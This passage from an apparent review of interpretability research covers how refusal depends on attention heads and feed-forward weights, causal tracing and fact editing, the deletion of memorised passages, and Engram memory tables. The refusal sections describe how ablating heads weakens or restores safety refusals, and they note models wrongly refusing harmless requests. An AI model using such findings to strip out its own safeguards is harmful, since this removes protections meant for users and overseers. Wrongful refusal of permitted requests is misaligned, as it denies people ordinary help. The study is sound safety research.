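A route from attention to feed-forward layers is a pathway in the broad sense, but it runs through much of the network and need not be dedicated to harmful requests. Zong and colleagues tested their transplants on 100 harmless requests that the aligned model wrongly refused. Transplanting the feed-forward weights that produced 61 proper refusals also reproduced 33 of the wrongful ones. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies a direction common to refusing dangerous requests and declining questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Joad and colleagues likewise removed a direction that served many kinds of non-compliance, although they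 also found one more specific to safety.

A 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, as described by Zong and colleagues, found that the parts of a model needed for safety can be partly separated from those needed for general usefulness. The safety-critical parts made up about 3% of the parameters, or 2.5% of the ranks (the independent directions in which a weight matrix acts). The separation was clearer in feed-forward layers than in attention. The route could still be long even with so few safety-critical weights, because they can be spread over many layers and can act on signals that the shared weights produce.

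### Groups of heads

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) tested whether refusal in Phi-4-mini depends on a single head by disabling one or more heads. People scored the answers without knowing which heads were disabled. The intact model refused all 33 harmful requests in the scored sample. It refused 32 with its strongest candidate head disabled, 30 with five or seven heads disabled in a single layer, and 8 with ten heads disabled across several layers.

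Phi-4-mini's refusals thus seem to need a group of heads spread over several layers, but no one head in particular. The experiment did not test ten random heads for comparison, so general damage could explain some of the drop in refusals. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because intervening on a mixed group of 26 heads left more refusals in place (14 of 33). In Gemma-2-2B, a similar intervention on groups of heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place.

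*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replaced one head's output at the last token of a refused prompt with its output from a prompt that the model had answered. The most effective heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 top-ranked heads from each of three models, and almost all refusals remained. Backup heads could have taken over, as they do when the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are removed. The results are therefore evidence that refusal does not depend on those heads alone, but they do not rule out a specialised group with spare capacity.

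### Heads that suppress refusal

Some attention heads appear to reduce refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the residual stream and applied it throughout the text. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the thinking and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a few attention heads whose outputs lowered the probe's score.

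Without intervention, two of the models gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in one benchmark. Ablating 3% of attention heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. These heads therefore seem to be necessary for much of the harmful compliance, and the models must have some capacity to refuse that the heads normally suppress.

Yin and colleagues caution that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve, so the measured effect may understate what the heads do. It could also overstate their role, because the main results include no comparison with random heads, and a damaged model that produces nonsense also gives fewer harmful answers.

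The high score during the thinking may not measure refusal either. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect harm instead. Weng and colleagues measured the two separately in six reasoning models from the Qwen family. Harmfulness stayed detectable throughout the thinking, but the feed-forward layers pushed only weakly towards refusal until just before the answer. The high score in the models that Yin and colleagues studied may therefore partly reflect harm that the model has detected before it starts to move strongly towards refusal.

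### Why the results conflict

The studies measure refusal differently. Zhou and colleagues counted harmful answers, so nonsense counted as safe, whereas Frank's human judges counted refusals, so nonsense would count as a loss of refusal. A damaged model's answers can also resemble refusals. When Huang and colleagues disabled 150 heads in Qwen-7B-Chat, 36% of its answers were of the form "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", up from none with 50 heads disabled. A judge that searches for apologies would wrongly count these answers as refusals. Measuring internal signals instead of behaviour is no safer. Frank found that changes in one such signal tracked refusals when all the interventions were pooled, but not among prompts that had received the same intervention.

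Differences between models may also matter. Llama-2-7b-chat dates from 2023, and later developers may have used more varied safety training that spread refusal over more components. Training can have that effect. When Huang and colleagues randomly switched off heads during safety training, the model's refusals then survived the loss of more heads. Size may matter too. In four pairs of models from the same generation, Frank found that the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model. To compare generations, Huang and colleagues applied one method to Llama-2, Llama-3 and two generations of Qwen. Disabling a moderate number of heads made harmful answers more common in the newer models too. This is evidence against a sharp break between generations, but the method disabled groups of heads, so the influence of a single head could still have changed.

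The method of ranking heads may matter most, because a researcher who removes the wrong heads will conclude that refusal is robust. In Qwen3-8B, Frank identified a head that helps to trigger refusal. Disabling it weakened the contributions of later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. Because this head acts mainly through other heads, it ranked 149th of 1,152 by direct contribution to refusal words, and a ranking by that measure would miss it. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by attention to the system prompt, which could miss heads that respond to the request itself.

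A controlled comparison would apply the same tests to aligned models from several generations, preferably of similar size. It would rank the attention heads by each of the competing methods on one set of requests, then measure the effects of altering them on another set. For each ranking, it would alter groups of increasing size by removing the heads' outputs, replacing them with averages or with outputs from other prompts, and making the heads' attention uniform. It would compare each group with many random groups of the same size and depth. Human judges would sort the answers into refusals, compliance and nonsense, and further tests would measure general ability and the refusal of harmless requests.

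If refusal has a small dedicated pathway, disabling one fixed group of heads should break refusal on new requests, whatever replaces the heads' output, and leave other abilities intact. If the pathway is dedicated but redundant, this should happen only when the group and its backups are removed together. If making attention uniform breaks refusal in every generation but removing or averaging the head's output does not, the jump from 0.04 to 0.64 came mostly from the misleading signal the altered head sent.

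## Recalling facts and memorised text

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have stored the Space Needle's location. Some models have an added memory module for facts, but an ordinary transformer has to store them in the same weights it uses for everything else.

Researchers have looked for two kinds of stored material, facts and memorised passages. A model that knows a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, can use it in many different sentences. A memorised passage is training text that the model repeats word for word when given the beginning. Experiments on the two have had different results, and an edit that stops a model reciting a passage may leave its knowledge of the same subject intact.

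### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of denoising experiment, to find where a model recalls a fact. It compares three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
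3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the saved activity at one token position in one layer.

The effect of that activity is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the outputs of the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of the attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

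Meng and colleagues also held the feed-forward layers at the last subject token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then had little effect, so the effect of restoration depended on those feed-forward layers. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause a similar drop in the effect. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

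As in other denoising experiments, the main result shows that the restored activity is sufficient to recover part of the answer, but not that it is necessary.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

If a middle feed-forward layer stores facts, changing its weights should change them. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, on this idea. It treats one weight matrix W in the layer as a memory that turns a key k, the layer's internal activity at the end of the subject's name, into a value v, the output that leads to the answer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a value that produces "Paris" and changes the matrix to

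W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and C keeps the disturbance to other stored values small. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the specified answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

A successful edit at the traced layer seems to confirm that the layer holds the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference one fact at a time, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers usually edited. They then edited each fact at several depths and scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91, for example,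 scores 0.9.

Facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 were no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from that last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing activity instead of restoring it did not predict editing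 success either.

Because the residual stream is additive, an edit might override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score of "Seattle". If an edit to layer 6 leads the model to add 8 to the score of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even though the later layers still add 5 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers.

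The "location" of a fact can therefore mean the place where restoring activity recovers the answer, the place where changing the weights produces a new answer, or the place whose removal prevents the model from recalling the fact. A successful edit identifies only the second. Tracing still provides evidence about the first, and it correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

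### Recall against reasoning

A separate question is whether recall has parts of its own that reasoning does not use. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared the model's activity on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, picked out the layers, heads and neurons that preferred one type, and zeroed or replaced their activity. Accuracy changed as follows:

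| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, equal number | −2% | −2% |

The pattern is what we would expect from specialised pathways, and the random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But the test had only 30 questions of each type, so a 15-point fall is four or five questions and a 2-point fall is less than one. Fartale and colleagues also appear to have selected and tested the components on the same questions, which favours the components they selected.

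The two sets of questions differ in more than the need to reason. A typical recall question asks for the capital of France. Some of the reasoning questions are olympiad puzzles that give sentences in a language such as Chickasaw with their English translations, then ask for new translations. Heads that respond more strongly to the puzzles may be responding to the unfamiliar words or the format. Another reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer this from memory.

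The claims about layers are even less well supported. Fartale and colleagues say that early layers serve recall and late layers serve reasoning, but they list only three layers as consistently specialised for reasoning, and two of those, layers 1 and 2, are early. They extend the pattern to the LLaMA-3 and Mistral families in their abstract, but their experiments used only the one Qwen model.

Other work places reasoning in the middle of the network. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads by whether they combine information from different parts of the model or merely preserve it. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. When they removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in order of score, reasoning accuracy fell most without the combining heads, less without random heads, and least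 without the preserving heads. This is evidence that reasoning depends on certain heads, but weaker evidence that only reasoning uses them, because recall might depend on them too.

### Removing weights that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) report a larger test of what recall shares with other abilities. They ranked parts of the weights by curvature instead of choosing components by comparing tasks. Curvature measures how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction.

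A memorised passage is fragile, so the model's error on it curves sharply along some directions in weight space, but those directions differ from passage to passage. A direction with low average curvature can therefore matter a great deal to very few texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest would average only 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text would average 1.

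To estimate the averages, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded how its inputs vary together (A) and how the error gradients at its output vary together (G). Pairing a principal direction v of A, with strength μ, and a principal direction u of G, with strength λ, gives one component of the matrix:

component = (uᵀWv) uvᵀ, with average curvature ≈ λμ

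The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up at least 60% of the total curvature, and sets the others to zero. For example, if the strengths are 4 and 1 in G and 2 and 1 in A, the four curvatures are their products: 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first makes up 53% of the total and the first two make up 80%, so the edit keeps the first two components and removes the other two.

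Merullo and colleagues applied this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, having searched for the layers where it best suppressed recitation. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
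| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with a source text in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

The TriviaQA results are the most useful for separating recall from reading because both were tested with the same kind of question. Accuracy fell by 13 points when the model had to remember the answer and by 4 points when it could find the answer in a text. Accuracy also seems to have fallen more for rarer facts. It barely changed for relations such as a country's largest city, but fell 78% from its original level for companies and their chief executives.

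Surprisingly, the edit impaired the model's arithmetic. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised sums or uses narrow, specialised directions to calculate. They also allow that low-curvature directions may contain precise machinery for arithmetic. If so, a skill that the edit impairs is not necessarily memorised.

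The edit did some general damage, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. It also impaired some logic, with the score on a task that involves following directions falling from 70.8% to 62.4%. The result is only half of a double dissociation, because no edit impaired logic while sparing recall. Logic may simply tolerate damage better than arithmetic does.

Merullo and colleagues also found such components without using curvature, through a standard decomposition that ranks the parts of a matrix by size and needs no data. Applied to layer 21, this method cut exact recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with a similar rise in perplexity. In a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, the curvature method suppressed more quotations, leaving 27.7% intact compared with 39.6% for the standard decomposition.

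A third method, Balanced Subnet, reduced recitation more than it reduced factual recall. It is given examples of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. Recitation of other training passages fell to 6.0%, while TriviaQA fell only from 78.0% to 76.6% and PopQA from 80.7% to 77.9%. However, scores on a third set of facts fell steeply, and the model still recited 60% of the quotations. When the edited model met a memorised passage, it often wrote "measure measure measure", so the edit may have made it break down at such passages instead of deleting them.

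### Deleting memorised passages

Researchers can stop recitation with far smaller interventions when they choose the weights for particular passages. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

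Researchers took 64 memorised passages and 64 that the model had seen but not memorised. At successive points in training, they simulated an update on each memorised passage and calculated how much each weight's change reduced the model's error on that passage. They then set the most influential weights in the finished model to zero.

In Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.02% of the weights stopped almost all recitation when the weights were chosen using scores from the first 2,000 of more than 100,000 training steps. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002% (fewer than 20,000 weights) was enough. The smaller interventions raised the average error on the control passages by less than 0.1, equivalent to lowering the probability of each correct token by about 10%. Results were similar in the other models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The word embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors at the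 model's input, had to be left out because zeroing weights there damaged ordinary text as quickly as memorised text.

Zeroing a single attention head, the first in the first layer of Pythia-1B, left the model able to recite only 6 of the 64 memorised passages, though it also raised the control error by about 0.25. Eichin and colleagues found no comparable head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. These larger models may spread the mechanism over more heads.

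Exact recitation is a strict measure because a single wrong token counts as failure. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time, independently, will complete 32 tokens without an error only 19% of the time, and at 90% only 3% of the time. A passage can therefore count as deleted while the model still predicts most of it. The intervention used the same 64 passages to choose the weights and to measure the result, so it shows that reciting those passages depends on very few weights, but not that all memorised text does.

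*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) covers much more text, with 20,000 memorised sequences for each Pythia model. It reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim memorisation in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. So heads that look dispensable for ordinary prediction may still help the model recite memorised text.

Finding which weights are necessary for recitation again doesn't reliably show where the text is stored. In Pythia, the updates most strongly aligned with the model's error as it learned a passage were in the feed-forward layers, but most of the weights that Eichin and colleagues zeroed were in attention. In OLMo, Merullo and colleagues stopped recitation by editing late feed-forward layers. To recite a passage, the model must recognise its beginning, retrieve the next token and repeat this without a mistake, so damage at any of these steps could stop it. Damage that only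 prevented the model from recognising the beginning would leave the stored text in place, and Merullo and colleagues warn that suppressed passages may return after further training.

### Why a memorising circuit forms

The training data can determine whether a network memorises at all. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains, tables giving the probability of each next symbol after the current one. K measures the diversity of the data.

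Suppose the network is given the sequence A B C A B A B. It can count what followed B earlier, C once and A once, and predict the two about equally. This method generalises to chains that were not in the training data. Alternatively, the network can infer that the sequence probably comes from a particular training chain and use the probabilities it has memorised for that chain. This method needs less of the sequence to make a good prediction but fails on new chains.

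With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, they first generalised and later switched to memorising. Above that, they should keep generalising however long training lasts, but the 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how the switch slowed as the number of chains grew.

Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each method by mean-ablating one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the generalising circuit, the first attention layer acts like the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit and the second like its induction heads, reading what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. In the memorising circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last feed-forward layer turns the average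 into a prediction:

φ = average of λ(previous symbol, symbol) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current symbol, φ)

Here λ is the code for a pair, φ is a summary that identifies the chain, and ψ is the calculation in the last feed-forward layer. Ablating connections one at a time can miss redundant ones, but networks restricted to slightly altered versions of these circuits kept much of their performance.

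Transplanting the summary gives stronger evidence for its role. When Gibson and colleagues inserted φ from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the network's predictions followed chain B. The attention heads Quirke studied did not pass this kind of test.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the circuits form relative to each other during training. Slowing the generalising circuit's learning, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled the threshold of 94 chains. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. With exactly 94 chains, some networks soon formed the generalising circuit while others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, even though they differed only in their random starting weights.

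These small networks memorise rules and apply them to new sequences, which resembles factual knowledge more than recited text. They also switch from generalising to memorising in an orderly way, which has no clear parallel in Pythia. Pythia-1B already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages by step 10,000, when its scores on a basic grammar test first levelled off.

Gibson and colleagues also trained networks whose second attention layer had to attend equally to every position, which prevented the usual generalising circuit from forming. With a residual stream of about 100 dimensions, which can hold a chain's full table of probabilities, these networks still generalised if the data were diverse enough. They used the same encode-and-average design that other networks use to memorise. So a trained network may rely on one circuit for a task it could have learned to do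 with another.

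## Built-in memory tables

Some transformers have a separate memory for facts, a large table of vectors that the model looks up as it processes text. Researchers can easily switch off such a table. The effect so far has ranged from the loss of most of a model's recall of obscure facts to no measurable change.

### How Engram works

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced one such table, Engram, in January 2026. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary transformers waste their early layers working out what familiar phrases refer to. In their example, taken from earlier research, a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents only the country of Wales at layer 2 and does not represent Diana herself until layer 6. A table could supply that representation in one step.

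At each token, Engram does the following:

1. It gives tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters the same identity number, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens, and separately the last three, and runs each group through eight hash functions. A hash function is a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns the tokens into a row number.
3. It reads that row from the hash function's own table and joins the 16 rows into one vector, e.
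4. It computes a gate from e and the current residual stream.
5. It multiplies the retrieved content by the gate, mixes in a little of the output from nearby earlier tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Hashing is necessary because about 99,000 distinct tokens make nearly 10 billion pairs and about 10^15 triples, far too many for each to have its own row. Different phrases therefore sometimes share a row, which is called a collision. Using eight tables for each phrase length reduces the effect of collisions, because two phrases that collide in one table rarely collide in all eight.

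The gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) ÷ √d )

and the gated content is α W_V e. Here h is the residual stream, d is its number of dimensions, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1 (with e here the mathematical constant, about 2.718). The row depends only on the last few tokens, but the gate also depends on whatever attention has brought into the stream from earlier text. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, the gate can shut it out.

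The gate is sensitive to small changes in the angle between the two vectors. Apart from learned scaling factors, the number inside σ is √d times the cosine of that angle. In a model with 2,560 dimensions, the gate is 0.5 when the vectors are perpendicular, 0.93 when the cosine is 0.05, and 0.07 when it is −0.05.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues put these modules at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the tables. Each module has a gate for each of the model's four parallel residual streams, so the model computes eight gates per token. In the examples they show, gates open at the end of set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". They chose to display the gates that best matched such patterns, and not all eight have a clear interpretation.

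### What language models lose without the table

Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested what the table contributes by suppressing its output in the trained model and leaving everything else in place. The model kept 29 to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the answer, it kept 81 to 93%. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts and that reading comprehension depends mostly on attention.

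They also warn that removing a part after training puts the model in a state it was never trained in, which may add noise on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore concentrate on facts and reading, the kinds of task affected most and least, so the results don't show how the other abilities are divided. The test formats also exaggerate the contrast slightly. C3, the reading test with 93% retention, is multiple-choice, so a model that guessed would still keep part of its score, while guessing on TriviaQA would score almost nothing.

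Cheng, Tian and colleagues trained a comparison model of the same total size on the same text, with additional expert sub-networks in place of the table. It scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 50.7% for the Engram model. With its table off, the Engram model retains 29% of its score, which leaves it at about 15%. The Engram model therefore needs its table for recall, but a model of this size trained without one can learn most of the same facts.

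The Engram model's advantage was larger on some reasoning tests, such as BBH, where it scored 55.9% and the comparison model 50.9%. Cheng, Tian and colleagues attribute this to the early layers having less to reconstruct. In line with this explanation, activity at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled that at about layer 12 of the comparison model. However, this comparison only measured similarity and did not involve intervening on the early layers.

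More recent models also depend on their tables, mainly for obscure facts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row to zero in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from another developer with a similar design. The scores, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Test | DeepSeek, table on | DeepSeek, table off | Qwen, table on | Qwen, table off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
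| PopQA (obscure facts) | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (search questions) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek's answers remained well formed but contained the wrong facts. The model lost 70% of its PopQA score but only 17% of its TriviaQA score. The earlier Engram model lost 71% of its TriviaQA score, so the newer model may also store well-known facts in its other weights.

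Zeroing the rows could do harm unrelated to the facts they contain. Chen and colleagues also ran a gentler test, in which they compressed each row to about one bit per number, leaving a rough copy of the original. DeepSeek's PopQA score fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 points for the quarter of questions about the least popular subjects, and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. The score did not fall when they used the rough rows only to compute the gates, but it fell by 4.0 points when they used them only for the retrieved content. The model therefore needs the particular contents of its rows, especially for rare subjects.

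The gates follow the same pattern. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one of the gates was 0.035 at "The", whose rows appeared about half a million times in a sample of ordinary text. The same gate was between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", whose rows appeared at most 15 times. DeepSeek correctly named Anthony Burgess with the full table but named the wrong author with the compressed table. The gates also depend on context. For the phrase "a good", the sum of their squares was 57 times as high in a sentence about the key to a good holiday as in one about a good and clear reason.

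### A table in an image generator

The same module seems to do something quite different in an image generator. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, added Engram to a transformer that generates a picture by predicting a 16 × 16 grid of tokens one at a time. Each token comes from a set of 4,096, and patches such as sky or fur recur in many pictures, so one might expect a table of local patterns to help.

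The model without a table scored 2.02 on FID, a measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). All seven versions with a table had about the same total number of parameters but scored worse, because the tables took parameters from the rest of the network.

Wang, He and colleagues then took one trained version and clamped its gates, which means they replaced the learned gate values with one fixed number at every token:

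| Gate | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 (table off) | 115.09 |
| 0.10 | 4.49 |
| 0.25 | 4.52 |
| Learned | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.92 |
| 0.75 | 6.30 |
| 1.00 | 6.53 |

These scores are comparable only with each other, because they come from 10,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, which raises them all. Closing the gate ruins the images, but a constant gate of 0.10 works slightly better than the learned one, so varying the gate by context doesn't help.

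Wang, He and colleagues take this as evidence against memory retrieval. That inference is only partly justified, because a constant gate leaves the lookup intact. The model still receives a different row for each combination of recent tokens, but at a fixed strength. Setting the gate to zero damages the model severely, but that is also a zero-ablation result, and mean ablation might do much less damage.

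Their donor probe tests the lookup more directly. While the model read a sequence it had generated earlier, they fed the hash functions tokens from a different image, the donor, and left the rest of the model's input unchanged. This is a form of scrambling. A matched donor was an image of the same class, such as another goldfish, and an adversarial donor was from a different class. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence and recorded where the model's original first choice ended up in the new ranking:

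| What the lookup received | KL divergence | Average rank of original first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 0.215 | 4.46 |
| Adversarial donor | 0.216 | 4.62 |
| Random donor | 0.321 | 6.07 |
| The same row every time | 2.27 | 292.94 |
| Noise in place of the learned rows | 4.03 | 1,313.50 |

Matched and adversarial donors had almost the same effect, so the table does not appear to hold information about particular classes. Random donors changed the predictions about one and a half times as much as the other two, so which rows the model receives matters to some extent, although Wang, He and colleagues describe all three kinds of donor as statistically indistinguishable.

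The probe is also a weak test of whether the table stores local patterns. The lookup depends on two or three neighbouring tokens, and two goldfish pictures can easily have different tokens at the same position. A table that stored useful information about small patches, and none about classes, could therefore produce equal scores for matched and adversarial donors. Even a matched donor lowered the original first choice to between fourth and fifth place on average, which would not happen if the address had no effect on the output.

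### Why noise can work if it is there from the start

For a last test, Wang, He and colleagues trained a new model whose table contained fixed random numbers. Its FID was 2.527, only 0.10 worse than the 2.426 of the model with a learned table. Its Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to classify, was better, at 284.7 against 259.4. By contrast, noise had ruined the predictions of the model trained with a learned table.

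A table of frozen random values still gives the network a consistent signal, because the same tokens always lead to the same row. Each row works like an arbitrary code name for its tokens, and the rest of the network can learn during training what that name should mean. The knowledge is therefore stored in the weights applied to the rows. Suppose one token pair has the row (1, 2) and another has (2, −1), and the model needs an output of 5 for the first and 0 for the second. Multiplying each row by the weights (1, 2) and adding up gives 1 + 4 = 5 and 2 − 2 = 0.

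If a researcher replaces the first row with (−2, 1) after training, the same weights give −2 + 2 = 0 instead of the 5 the model needs. New noise breaks the learned relation between the rows and the weights that read them. It may also contain numbers of a size or pattern that the model never received in training. The donor results suggest that these unfamiliar numbers do a lot of harm, because genuine rows from the wrong context did less than a tenth as much damage as noise.

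Unlike a table of random noise, a learned table can hold a freely chosen vector in every row. If the vectors are random, a fixed set of reading weights can map only a limited number of them to exactly the right meanings. This difference might matter little for image patches, which the model can often predict from their surroundings, but a great deal for thousands of unrelated facts.

The model with no table scored 2.02, better than either version, so the small effect of noise is not evidence that the pathway itself improves the images. Wang, He and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the module's benefit to the extra route rather than to the table's contents. The trained model depends on the route, although the task does not require it.

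Language models have benefited from the contents of a frozen table. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) filled a table with a larger language model's internal activity on three million common phrases of two to four tokens. They then trained a smaller model that could read this table but not change it, and that used an ordinary Engram table for all other phrases. In models with 0.92 billion trainable parameters, the average score on nine tests was 45.62 without a table and 45.03 with Engram alone. With the frozen table it was 45.83, 46.42 or 46.98, depending on which larger model had supplied the contents.

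The differences among those last three scores suggest that the contents of the rows matter, though some kinds of content may simply have been easier for the smaller model to read. The experiment did not include a table of frozen random noise, so it does not show how much of the gain would have come from rows that served only as arbitrary labels.

### The gates that closed in Metis-1.6

A trained model can also stop using its table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Metis-1.6, a pair of language models that one researcher built from scratch and released in October 2026. Both models run all their layers twice for each token. The larger, Logos, had 1.77 billion parameters in its tables and 10.23 billion in the rest of the network.

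After pretraining on about 805 billion tokens and a further stage on long documents, the average gate in Logos was between 0.0001 and 0.0031, depending on the layer and the pass. When Vollmer then deleted the tables, the model's error on ordinary prose fell negligibly, from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte. In the smaller model, Praxis, it rose from 0.78110 to 0.78123. Even after further training on instructions and conversations, the largest average gate was only 0.0141, and Vollmer released both models without the tables.

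The memory may still have been useful on rare tokens, despite these averages. An average gate of 0.0003 could come from a gate that opens to 0.9 on one token in 3,000 and stays shut otherwise. If deleting the table raised the error by 2 nats (the unit of error used in training) on one token in 10,000, the average error would rise by only 0.0002 nats. Chen and colleagues found their largest losses on questions about obscure subjects, and Vollmer does not report testing such questions with the table on and off. Still, a memory that held a substantial share of the model's knowledge would very probably have produced larger averages.

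Vollmer offers two explanations but does not test them. The first is that the tables were redundant, because the first layers of Metis already contain convolutions that combine each token with the three before it and may have captured local patterns before the table lookup. The second is that collisions made the tables noisy. Each of the 16 tables had only about 1.73 million rows for hundreds of billions of tokens of text, so common and rare phrases would have shared rows, and training would have closed the gates to keep out the noise.

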